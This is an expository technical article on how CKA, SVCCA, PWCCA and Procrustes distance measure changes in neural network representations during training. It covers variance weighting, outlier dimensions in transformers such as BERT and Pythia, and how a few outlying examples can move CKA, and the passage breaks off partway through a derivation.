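# Reliability of CKA and SVCCA for measuring how representations change during training

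## What is measured when two checkpoints are compared

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) measure how similar the activations of two neural network layers are on the same inputs. Each gives a single score between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. Researchers use both to compare separately trained networks, different layers of one network, and the same layer at different points in its training. Some have concluded from comparisons across training that layers near the input, or structures that form early in training, soon stop changing. Whether the scores support that conclusion depends first on what goes into them and what they leave out.

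### From a checkpoint to a matrix

A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved at one step of training. To see what a layer does at that step, a researcher loads the checkpoint, runs a fixed set of inputs through the network and records the output of every neuron in the layer. For n inputs and p neurons, these outputs form a matrix with n rows and p columns, which is the layer's representation. BERT base, a language model that appears in many of these studies, has 768 neurons in each hidden layer, so each matrix has 768 columns.

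A row can represent part of an input. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), who proposed CKA for comparing representations in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, gave each token (a word or piece of a word) its own row, so 3,000 sentences gave 75,804 rows. For image networks, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, gave each pixel position its own row when they compared the same layer at two points in training. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, averaged over positions instead.

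Comparing two such matrices column by column, neuron against neuron, fails for separately trained networks because the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the function the network computes. Finding the right shuffle doesn't solve the problem, because some neurons have no close counterpart. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers of identical design from different random starting weights. The four ended within 0.2 percentage points of one another in accuracy, but when each neuron was matched to its closest counterpart in another network, the correlations in the first convolutional layer ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. They suggest that one network may use six neurons to cover a set of features, such as faces, for which another uses five,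 leaving one neuron without a partner. The measures below therefore compare whole layers.

### Centering, variance and the Gram matrix

A layer of two neurons and four inputs is enough to show the ingredients.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1, centered | Neuron 2, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

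Centering subtracts each neuron's mean over the inputs (here 3 and 1), so a constant level of activity has no effect. The variance of a neuron is the mean of its squared centered values, which is 4 for neuron 1 and 1 for neuron 2. A weighted combination of neurons is called a direction, and its variance is calculated the same way. The principal components of a representation are its uncorrelated directions, ordered from highest to lowest variance. In this example the two neurons are already uncorrelated, so they are the principal components, with 80% and 20% of the total variance.

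The Gram matrix sets the neurons aside and lists the dot product between every pair of inputs:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | −3 | −5 |
| B | 3 | 5 | −5 | −3 |
| C | −3 | −5 | 5 | 3 |
| D | −5 | −3 | 3 | 5 |

Inputs A and B lie on the same side of the representation, and A and D lie on opposite sides. Reordering the neurons or otherwise rotating the space doesn't change the pairwise similarities between inputs. Layers of different widths also give similarity tables of the same size, as long as the inputs are the same.

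### Five measures

In the formulas, X and Y are two centered representations of the same n examples. The Frobenius norm, written with a subscript F, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The nuclear norm, written with an asterisk, is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The singular values of a centered representation are proportional to the standard deviations of its principal components.

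Linear CKA is the normalized overlap of the two Gram matrices:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

The score is high when inputs that lie close together in one representation also lie close together in the other. The formula doesn't explicitly contain the Gram matrices, but squaring the dot products between every neuron of X and every neuron of Y and adding them up gives the same number as multiplying the two Gram matrices entry by entry and adding up the products. In the example, both sums are 272 when X is compared with itself. Other measures of similarity between inputs can replace the dot product. Kornblith and colleagues tried a Gaussian kernel, got similar results in most experiments, and kept the linear version as their default.

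Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) works with directions:

$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\;Yv_i)$$

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes the activations X and Y from the two checkpoints and finds the direction in each whose values over the inputs correlate most strongly. It then finds the next such pair among directions uncorrelated with those already found, and repeats this until it has as many pairs as the narrower layer has dimensions. Researchers reduce the resulting list of correlations to one score by taking either their mean or the mean of their squares, and the choice matters when comparing scores across papers.

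SVCCA puts a filter in front of CCA. Its first step is a singular value decomposition of each representation, after which only the leading principal components remain, enough to explain a set share of the variance, usually 99%. Its second step runs CCA on the components that are left, k of them in X and m in Y, and averages the correlations:

$$\bar\rho=\frac{1}{\min(k,m)}\sum_i\rho_i$$

SVCCA removes the low-variance directions, which Raghu and colleagues regarded as mostly noise, and then averages the correlations between the best-aligned directions that remain. The main text of *SVCCA* defines the cutoff as 99% of the variance, but the appendix applies the threshold to the sum of the singular values. In the example above, neuron 2 accounts for 20% of the variance but a third of that sum, so the appendix's rule tends to keep more components.

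Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos and colleagues proposed a year later, keeps all the correlations and weights them instead:

$$\mathrm{PWCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle|$$

Here h_i holds the values of the i-th canonical direction of X on the inputs, scaled to unit length, and x_j is the j-th neuron's column of X. A correlation gets more weight if its direction accounts for more of the neurons' activations. The weights come from X alone, so swapping X and Y can change the score.

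The Procrustes distance is older than any application to neural networks:

$$d^2(X,Y)=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert Y-XQ\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*$$

The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the distance that remains after the best possible rotation or reflection of one representation onto the other, so 0 means a perfect match. Papers normalize it differently. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first scale both matrices to a norm of 1 and use the squared distance, which runs from 0 to 2. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) divides the distance by the norm of one matrix, Y, and subtracts the result from 1, which gives a similarity score that can fall below zero. For layers of unequal width, *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*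 (2024) recommends padding the narrower matrix with columns of zeros.

Suppose a later checkpoint of the two-neuron layer differs from the original in one of three ways. The neurons swap roles, neuron 2's centered values double, or neuron 2's values on the four inputs change to (1, −1, −1, 1), a pattern uncorrelated with its old one. The scores below use the mean correlation for CCA and Ding and colleagues' convention for Procrustes.

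| Change | CKA | CCA | SVCCA | PWCCA | Procrustes (squared distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons swap roles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Neuron 2 doubles | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Neuron 2 replaced | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

CKA gives a bigger change for amplifying a neuron's activations than for replacing what it encodes, while every other measure ranks the two in the opposite order. This is because CKA weights directions by their variance, and neuron 2 had little variance to begin with.

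### Which changes leave a score untouched

A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to a representation never changes the score. Three kinds of transformation matter here. A rotation, which here includes reflections and reorderings of neurons, preserves all distances between inputs. Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same factor. An invertible linear map mixes and stretches the neurons' activations in a way that another linear map can undo, and it can greatly distort distances.

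| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | invariant | invariant | not invariant |
| CCA | invariant | invariant | invariant |
| SVCCA | invariant | invariant | only if truncation keeps the same subspace |
| PWCCA | not invariant | invariant | not invariant |
| Procrustes distance | invariant | only after normalization | not invariant |

The first four rows follow Kornblith and colleagues. For the last, *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the plain Procrustes distance is invariant only to rotation, but becomes invariant to scale as well if the user normalizes the matrices first. The entry for PWCCA is compatible with its perfect score for the doubled neuron. If an invertible map turns X exactly into Y, all the canonical correlations are 1, so their weighted mean is also 1. When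 some correlations are below 1, the weights affect the score, and they depend on how the activity of X is spread over individual neurons, which a rotation of X changes.

Researchers have disagreed about whether a measure should be invariant to invertible maps. Raghu and colleagues wanted this invariance in 2017. A layer's activations usually pass straight into the next layer's weights, so if an invertible map distorts the activations, the next layer can apply the inverse and produce the same output. On this view, the distortion makes no difference to how the network operates. The invariance also allows comparisons between networks that have no natural alignment. Morcos and colleagues agreed, and had a practical result to support the position. Their CCA-based measure showed a difference between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random labels, while plain cosine and Euclidean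 distances did not.

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues argued that a similarity measure should not be invariant to all invertible linear maps. They proved that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, such a measure gives every full-rank representation the same score, because some invertible linear map turns any one into any other. Their more basic objection was that training depends on scale. Even in a linear model, gradient descent learns first along the input directions with the largest variance, so if training stops early, the solution depends on the scale of each direction. Scale also carries information shared across networks. Networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large principal components, and therefore similar distances between examples, which image-generation methods such as style transfer rely on. Rotating the inputs, however, does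 not change the dynamics of gradient descent in a linear model. They therefore preferred a measure invariant to rotation and uniform scaling but not to any broader class of maps.

One test of a similarity measure is whether it can match each layer of a network to its counterpart in a network of the same design trained from different starting weights. Across ten 10-layer convolutional networks, linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% at best for SVCCA and 11.1% for PWCCA. This large gap did not appear in Transformer encoders, where every measure did reasonably well. For activations taken after layer normalization, CCA with squared correlations (87.8%) was more accurate than linear CKA (78.6%).

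The 2017 argument depends on the next layer being free to adapt, while the 2019 argument depends on geometry mattering in its own right. There is reason to prefer CCA and its relatives for checking whether the same information is still linearly recoverable, and CKA or the Procrustes distance for checking whether the layout of the examples has changed. The CCA family makes it easier to conclude that a layer has "stopped changing", because the layer can keep stretching and remixing its activations without lowering the score.

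### Two checkpoints share a coordinate system

Most of this machinery exists because separately trained networks have no common order of neurons. Two checkpoints of one run do have one. Neuron 17 at step 10,000 is still neuron 17 at step 20,000, connected to the same neighbours through weights that moved there gradually. A researcher can simply subtract one representation from the other and divide the size of the difference by the size of the original:

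$$\frac{\lVert X_{\text{later}}-X_{\text{earlier}}\rVert_F}{\lVert X_{\text{earlier}}\rVert_F}$$

For the two-neuron layer, direct subtraction gives 0.45 when neuron 2 doubles, 0.63 when it takes on a new pattern and 1.41 when the neurons swap roles. The swap is now the largest of the three changes, though none of the five measures detects it. It also matters to the network, because the layer above applies particular weights to each neuron and would receive the wrong signals after a swap unless those weights had changed to match. Direct subtraction has the opposite weakness, because it counts a change as large even when the layer above has fully compensated for it.

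Some recent papers use the shared coordinates. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, subtracts the vectors of adjacent checkpoints and analyses these updates separately from the accumulated state. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) correlates middle-layer activations between every pair of checkpoints to find abrupt shifts during language model training.

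### Similarity to the final checkpoint, and to the previous one

A similarity score compares two checkpoints, so a curve over training needs a fixed rule for choosing the second. The most common choice is the last checkpoint of the run. Raghu and colleagues plotted each layer's SVCCA similarity to its own final state over training and concluded that layers broadly settle from the bottom up. Later studies applied the same design to language models, mostly Pythia, a family of open models published with their intermediate checkpoints. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) uses CKA to track how Pythia's layers converge at different model sizes. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) compares checkpoints taken every 10,000 steps with the last one, using its own similarity score.

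A curve of similarity to the final checkpoint always ends at exactly 1, because the last checkpoint is compared with itself. A rise towards 1 is therefore not evidence that a layer has settled, since a layer that drifted at a constant pace until the final step would also produce one. How early the curve approaches 1 and whether it then stays flat are more informative, but both depend on the quantity plotted. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026), Pythia's CKA similarity to its final state was already high after 5,000 steps, about 4% of training, whereas the share of variance on the first principal component did not stabilize until roughly 25%.

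The other usual plot compares each checkpoint with the one before it, which shows how fast the representation is changing at each stage but not how close it is to its final state. This plot can hide a large total change made up of small steps. For example, in a layer with a single neuron, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the neuron's old and new responses. If the vector of responses turns by 5 degrees in the same direction between each checkpoint and the next, neighbouring checkpoints always have a CKA of 0.99. After 18 intervals the vector has turned 90 degrees, and the CKA between the first and last checkpoints is 0. The curve also depends on the spacing of checkpoints, since closer checkpoints look more alike, and on the learning rate. A schedule that shrinks the updates towards the end of training is enough to make neighbouring checkpoints more similar.

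Fine-tuning studies sometimes use the starting model as the fixed reference. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) computes CKA between each fine-tuning checkpoint and the pre-trained model, so a falling curve indicates that the representations are drifting away from the pre-trained ones.

### Two meanings of "early"

Papers on image networks often call the layers near the input "early layers". The phrase "early representations stay stable" can therefore mean either that lower layers reach their final form sooner than upper ones or that structures formed in the first part of training survive to the end.

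The claim that lower layers settle first and the claim that structures formed early in training persist do not imply each other. A lower layer may settle well before the rest of the network even though none of what it represented in the first thousand steps remains. A structure in an upper layer may form early and persist while the directions around it keep changing, which keeps the layer's overall score low. Plotting each layer's similarity to the final checkpoint provides evidence about the first claim, but testing the second requires following particular structures from the moment they appear. Morcos and colleagues did a version of this by selecting the 100 canonical directions that had converged most by the middle of training and the 100 that had converged least, then tracking both groups at other times. *Crosscoding Through Time* uses a crosscoder, a model that learns one set of features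 across several checkpoints, so that researchers can sort features into those that emerge, last or vanish. A single score for a whole layer does not separate these cases, because a moderate value can come from a few directions that changed completely or from many that changed a little.

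## Why CKA mainly reports the highest-variance directions

The drop in CKA between two checkpoints depends more on how much variance the changed directions had than on how many directions changed. In the two-neuron layer above, neuron 2 held a fifth of the variance, and replacing it lowered CKA only to 0.94. Variance is often spread far less evenly in real layers, and a few directions can then determine the score almost entirely.

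### The weights in the formula

Kornblith and colleagues made this weighting explicit by rewriting linear CKA in terms of principal components. A singular value decomposition splits each centered representation into three parts:

$$X=U_X\Sigma_XV_X^{\top},\qquad Y=U_Y\Sigma_YV_Y^{\top}$$

Each column of the first matrix, written u, lists the values of one principal component on all n inputs, scaled to unit length. The middle matrix holds the singular values. Their squares, written λ, are the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix and are proportional to the components' variances. The last matrix records how the neurons combine into each component. Putting both decompositions into the numerator of CKA gives

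$$\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2=\lVert \Sigma_YU_Y^{\top}U_X\Sigma_X\rVert_F^2=\sum_i\sum_j\lambda_i^X\lambda_j^Y\langle u_i^X,u_j^Y\rangle^2$$

The two V matrices drop out because they only rotate the result, and a rotation leaves the Frobenius norm unchanged. The same substitution in the denominator leaves only eigenvalues:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j\lambda_i^X\lambda_j^Y\langle u_i^X,u_j^Y\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_i^X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_j^Y)^2}}$$

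Since the columns are centered and have unit length, the dot product in angle brackets is the correlation between one component of X and one component of Y. CKA squares each correlation, multiplies it by the variances of both components and adds up the results. A component that stays the same between two checkpoints therefore contributes its variance squared. A component with ten times the variance of another counts a hundred times as much. For the two-neuron layer, with variances of 4 and 1, the weights are 16 and 1. Losing the smaller component leaves 16/17, the 0.94 above.

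CCA with squared correlations sums the same terms without weights and divides by the number of dimensions. Linear regression, which measures how much of X's variance a linear fit from Y can recover, weights each term by the variance in X alone. Kornblith and colleagues showed that a regularized form of CCA can move gradually between CCA, linear regression and CKA, but they left open whether another weighting would suit neural networks better.

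### One large direction and 500 small ones

Suppose a layer has one direction with a variance of 50 and 500 directions with a variance of 0.1 each, so the large direction holds half of the total variance. At a later checkpoint, unrelated directions of the same variance have replaced either the 500 small directions or the large one. The scores below assume enough inputs that unrelated directions show no chance correlation. The Procrustes overlap is the nuclear norm of the cross-product of X and Y divided by the product of their Frobenius norms, so 1 is a perfect match.

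| Change | Share of variance replaced | CKA | Mean CCA | Procrustes overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 small directions replaced | 50% | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| One large direction replaced | 50% | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.5 |

Suppose a representation has one direction with variance 50 and 500 directions with variance 0.1 each, and training replaces all the small directions. CKA weights each direction by its squared variance, so the large direction has a weight of 50², or 2,500, and the small ones together have a weight of 500 × 0.1², or 5. CKA is therefore 2,500/2,505, or about 0.998. Mean CCA weights all directions equally, so it is 1/501, or about 0.002. The Procrustes overlap adds up the variances without squaring them, so it is 0.5, and it would also be 0.5 if training replaced only the large direction.

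The participation ratio measures this imbalance as an effective number of dimensions. It is the squared sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares. This layer has 501 directions, but its participation ratio is 4.0.

The CKA of 0.998 describes the first change well if the low-variance directions contained only noise, since the layer is then essentially the same as before. But if those directions contained 500 weak but useful features, the layer has lost nearly all of its features and CKA has hardly changed.

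The same bias appears when researchers optimize the score directly. Cloos (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, adjusted synthetic datasets to maximize their similarity to a target dataset. The synthetic data matched the target's highest-variance component first, and it matched the lower-variance components much earlier when optimized for a version of the Procrustes distance than for CKA. A dataset can therefore reach a high CKA while lacking most of the target's components.

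### Deleting components from BERT

Ding and colleagues tested how much of a representation they could remove before each measure showed a notable change. They took a layer of a pre-trained BERT base model, deleted its principal components one at a time, starting with the smallest, and compared what was left with the original. They judged whether a distance was large by comparing it with the average distance, on the same measure, between BERT models trained from different random seeds. The seed sets the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

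At each stage of the deletion, they also trained a probe, a simple classifier that tests what information can be read from a representation. The probe labeled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. With the full last layer, it was right 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The table gives the point at which each measure's distance first exceeded its cross-seed baseline. The counts of remaining components follow from the layer's width of 768.

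| Measure | Components deleted | Components left | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

By the time the CKA distance passed its baseline, the probe had lost 17 of the 30 percentage points that separated it from guessing. The order of the measures is what the formulas predict. When the smallest components disappear and the others stay as they were, the two scores are

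$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}},\qquad \text{Procrustes overlap}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i}}$$

Deleting all 500 small directions in the earlier example would leave CKA at 0.999 and the Procrustes overlap at 0.71. Training is more likely to replace components than to delete them. Replacement lowers CKA somewhat faster because the square root disappears from its formula, but CKA still weights each direction by its squared variance.

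In the supplement, Ding and colleagues repeated the deletion on layers 8 to 12 of ten BERT models. In every one of those layers, CKA tracked the loss of probe accuracy less closely than the Procrustes distance or PWCCA did, so the result isn't limited to the last layer. However, the cross-seed baseline is lenient for studying a single run, because a change between two checkpoints can matter even if it is smaller than the difference between two separately trained networks.

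### Outlier dimensions in transformers

Many transformers, the type of network behind BERT, GPT-2 and Pythia, have something like the dominant direction in this example. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and a few coordinates of this vector often take values far outside the range of the rest. Researchers call these coordinates outlier dimensions or rogue dimensions.

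Papers identify these dimensions in different ways. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) uses the learned parameters of layer normalization, which rescales each activation vector, then multiplies every coordinate by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. The paper selects coordinates whose scaling factor and bias are both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) uses the activations themselves, and defines a coordinate as an outlier if its median value is among the most extreme 1% of all activations in the layer. This definition excludes massive activations, which are even larger but occur only on particular tokens.

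CKA depends on variance, but neither definition refers to it. Centering removes a large learned bias but not the effect of a large scaling factor, which increases the differences between the activations for different inputs.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much such coordinates dominate comparisons between tokens in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They split the cosine similarity of 500,000 random pairs of tokens into the contributions of the 768 coordinates. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed about 99% of the average similarity. They then removed the top coordinates and measured how much of the variation in the original similarities the new ones explained. In BERT's layer 11, the new similarities explained less than 5% after one coordinate was removed. In GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 82% after removing one coordinate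 and 23% after removing three. For Word2Vec, an older model that gives each word one fixed vector, it was 99.8% after removing the top coordinate.

Unlike CKA, cosine similarity doesn't center activations, so part of this effect would vanish in CKA. Two of the paper's other results apply to it more directly. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, one to three coordinates had such high variance that they still drove the differences between token pairs after centering. Timkey and van Schijndel also reached similar conclusions with Euclidean distance. Centering doesn't change the distances between inputs, and those distances are enough to compute the centered Gram matrix that CKA compares.

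These coordinates often respond to narrow features of the input. In the models that Timkey and van Schijndel tested, the highest-variance coordinates were particularly sensitive to full stops and to the first position. A CKA score that depends mainly on a coordinate sensitive to full stops would stay high as long as the network kept representing full stops in the same way.

A network's predictions may or may not depend on the directions that dominate a similarity measure. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual coordinates to zero in one layer at a time. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had almost no influence on the predictions. By contrast, when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled two outlier dimensions in all 12 layers of BERT base, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling random pairs barely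 changed it. Disabling the two outlier dimensions only in the last layer also had little effect, so the two findings are compatible.

In newer models, even the last layer can be sensitive to the removal of outlier dimensions. Macocco and colleagues zeroed 4 to 38 of them in the last layer of each of eight language models, and next-word accuracy fell by 4.7 to 19.2 percentage points in six of the models. In most of the models, the outliers pushed predictions towards very common words such as "the", and the other dimensions had to outweigh this effect whenever a rarer word was correct.

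### When outlier dimensions appear in training

Kovaleva and colleagues trained a smaller model, BERT medium, from scratch and saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. The scaling factors and biases began to move away from their starting values after about 50,000 steps, around when the loss began to fall. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) followed a BERT base model for up to two million steps and found the same two outlier dimensions at every checkpoint. Removing each dimension separately showed that one became important early in training and the other considerably later.

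In Pythia-12b, Macocco and colleagues counted the last layer's outlier dimensions over training and zeroed them at each stage:

| Training step | Outlier dimensions | Also outliers at the end | Accuracy | Accuracy with outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 2,000 | 7 | 3 | 26.4% | 26.5% |
| 3,000 | 22 | 7 | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 31.1% | 30.7% |
| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6% | 34.3% |
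| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1% | 35.7% |
| Final | 36 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |

The model had 38 outlier dimensions at step 4,000, and zeroing them lowered performance by just 0.4 percentage points. Only 11 of them were still outliers at the end of training, and the importance of the outlier dimensions also changed a good deal after step 4,000. CKA could miss much of this turnover because it is invariant to rotation. Its value doesn't depend on which coordinates carry the large values, as long as the pattern across inputs stays the same.

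The growth of one outlier direction can also produce a misleading CKA curve that rises steeply early and then plateaus. Suppose that every direction in the 501-direction layer starts with a variance of 0.1, and that one grows to 50 during training while all 501 keep encoding what they encoded at the start. Mean CCA with the final checkpoint is 1 throughout, but CKA with the final checkpoint starts at 0.09, reaches 0.45 when the growing direction has a variance of 1, and reaches 0.93 when its variance is 5, a tenth of its final value. The other 500 directions add almost nothing to that value. If they were completely unrelated to their final state at that point, CKA would still be 0.91.

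It is uncertain how often this happens in real runs, because counts of outlier dimensions don't show how much of the variance those dimensions account for. Pythia may be less susceptible than BERT. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) compared models fine-tuned on several tasks and found 62 different outlier dimensions in BERT but only 4 in Pythia-70M. That Pythia model is much smaller than the one Macocco and colleagues examined. In GPT-2, the three largest outliers were the same before and after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning increased the variance of the existing outliers. Such dimensions could keep CKA high between a pre-trained model and its fine-tuned versions.

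Part of the variance profile may come from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Most language models use Adam or a close relative, which scales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) connected outlier activations to optimizers of this kind and effectively eliminated them with a variant called OrthoAdam. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that kurtosis, which here indicates how far a few coordinates stand out from the rest, increased greatly during training, but less at a lower learning rate. Drawing on this work, *S2D* (2026) argues that the dominant directions carry meaningful information but that their extreme size is mostly a by-product of optimization. Experiments that set a coordinate to zero show that a finished network relies on it, which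 is compatible with this argument because another network might learn the same task without any coordinate that large.

If that is right, CKA's weights partly reflect the choice of optimizer. But lowering the kurtosis may not solve the problem, because a network could spread one high-variance direction over hundreds of coordinates. No single coordinate would then have unusually high variance, but the direction would dominate CKA just as much.

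### What standardizing or removing them does

Standardization subtracts each neuron's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so every neuron has a variance of 1. If each of the 501 directions is a single neuron, standardizing both checkpoints reverses the CKA result. Replacing the 500 small directions lowers the score to 0.002, and replacing the large one leaves it at 0.998.

Standardizing neurons works less well when they share a signal, because it equalizes variance across neurons, not across principal components. In a layer of 768 standardized neurons in which every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component still holds half of the variance. Standardization also gives nearly silent neurons as much influence as active ones, which can amplify noise, and it makes CKA no longer invariant to rotation. The loss of invariance is less of a problem for two checkpoints of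 one run, since their neurons correspond. But dividing each checkpoint by its own standard deviations removes any growth or shrinkage of individual neurons from the comparison. Dividing both by the standard deviations of one reference checkpoint would preserve these changes.

A second remedy is to subtract the mean and remove the top few principal components. Timkey and van Schijndel tested both this and standardization on cosine similarity, comparing the results with human ratings of word similarity. Standardization did best, improving the match with human ratings in nearly all layers. Removing the top seven components generally helped, but the match remained poor in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. The result depended heavily on the number removed, and in RoBERTa removing only the first component worked better. After standardization, later layers matched human ratings about as well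 as the middle ones, or better. At least for word meaning, a few coordinates therefore seem to explain why earlier studies concluded that the quality of representations declines towards the output.

The removed part can still matter to the network even when removing it improves the match with human ratings. In Pythia-12b, the outlier dimensions account for 8.7 percentage points of accuracy, and without them the model predicts 11,116 distinct tokens on the test passages instead of 7,504. A comparison that leaves these dimensions out misses any change in this part of the computation. Removing the top components separately at each checkpoint can also mean comparing different parts of the representation, because the first component at step 1,000 may encode something quite different from the first component at the end of training.

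### The case for weighting by variance

The justification for CKA's strong weighting of large principal components is that separately trained networks tend to share them. Kornblith and colleagues took two networks trained on CIFAR-10, multiplied each principal component of the first by each network's Gram matrix, and compared the lengths and directions of the two results. They were similar for the largest components. The shared part had far fewer dimensions than the layer. In the 64-neuron layer before the output, it had about ten, the same as the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

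The smaller components vary more from seed to seed. Ding and colleagues suggest that random starting weights add noise mainly to unimportant components, and that CCA gives this noise too much influence. They compared BERT models trained from different seeds. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. Under CKA, the two layer 7s were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layers 4 or 10 of the same model. CKA's tolerance of small distortions is useful for recognizing the same layer in another network.

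The argument has less force for two checkpoints of one run, which start from the same weights. Random choices of training data still add some noise to their small components, but learning also adds features to them, and low variance alone doesn't distinguish the two. In BERT's last layer, including the roughly 745 smallest components raised sentiment accuracy from 63% to 80%, so treating them as noise would be a mistake, at least there.

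## How a few outlying examples can raise or lower CKA

One direction can hold most of a layer's variance because all the inputs differ along it, or because a few inputs lie extremely far out along it. An input 100 times as far from the mean as a typical one adds as much variance as 10,000 typical inputs. CKA weights directions by their squared variance, so a few such inputs can determine a whole layer's score. They lower the score if they are outliers at only one checkpoint and raise it if they are outliers at both.

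### The subset-translation theorem

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how CKA responds when part of a dataset moves. The preprint became a paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2023. Start with a centered representation X of n examples and make a copy. In the copy, leave a subset S where it is and shift every other example by a distance c in one direction v. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

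$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\mathrm{mean}\,\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)}$$

Here ρ is the share of examples that stay in place. The fraction ρ/(1−ρ) is 1 when half of the examples stay and close to 0 when very few do. The middle fraction is the squared length of S's mean vector divided by the average squared length of all the vectors, so it is large only if S already stood apart from the rest. PR(X) is the participation ratio of the original representation. The limit doesn't depend on the direction v.

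The limit can be as high as 1. If half of the examples are at one point and the other half are at the opposite point, all three factors equal 1, and moving the two halves further apart leaves CKA at 1. CKA falls when the shift creates a division that was not already the main feature of the representation.

The proof rests on what the shift does to the Gram matrix. After centering, the copy equals X plus c times a matrix zvᵀ. The column z has the value ρ for each example that moved and −(1−ρ) for each that stayed. The copy's Gram matrix therefore contains the original Gram matrix K, some cross terms that grow with c, and the term c²zzᵀ. For large c, the last term swamps everything else. It has rank one, and its entries record only whether two examples belong to the same group. Normalization cancels the c², which leaves

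$$\mathrm{CKA}\to\frac{z^{\top}Kz}{\lVert z\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F}$$

The numerator equals n²ρ²‖x̄_S‖², and the squared norm of z is nρ(1−ρ). The Frobenius norm of K is n times the mean squared length, divided by the square root of the participation ratio. Substituting these gives the theorem. Davari and colleagues reach the same result by expanding the dot products pair by pair and keeping only the highest powers of c.

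If a flat boundary separates S from the other examples, v can be chosen parallel to it, so that the boundary separates the two groups with the same margin however far S is shifted. A classifier that uses this boundary makes the same decisions even as CKA falls towards the limit. The shift also has no effect on the next layer if that layer's incoming weight vectors are orthogonal to v.

### One example in ten thousand

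Another corollary covers a single outlying example. Suppose a representation has 10,000 examples and a participation ratio of 25, and one example whose norm equals the root-mean-square norm moves away from the rest. Because centering removes any shift that all examples share, moving this example is equivalent to moving the other 9,999 the opposite way, so ρ is 1/10,000. As the example moves farther away, CKA approaches 1/9,999 × 1 × 5, or about 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 examples keep their positions relative to one another.

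That limit describes an infinite distance, and the approach to it is slow. If distances are in typical norms, the Frobenius norm of K is 10,000/5, or 2,000. Suppose the example moves along a direction that had almost no variance before. The cross terms then vanish, and the shift adds a term of size c² to the Gram matrix that hardly overlaps with K:

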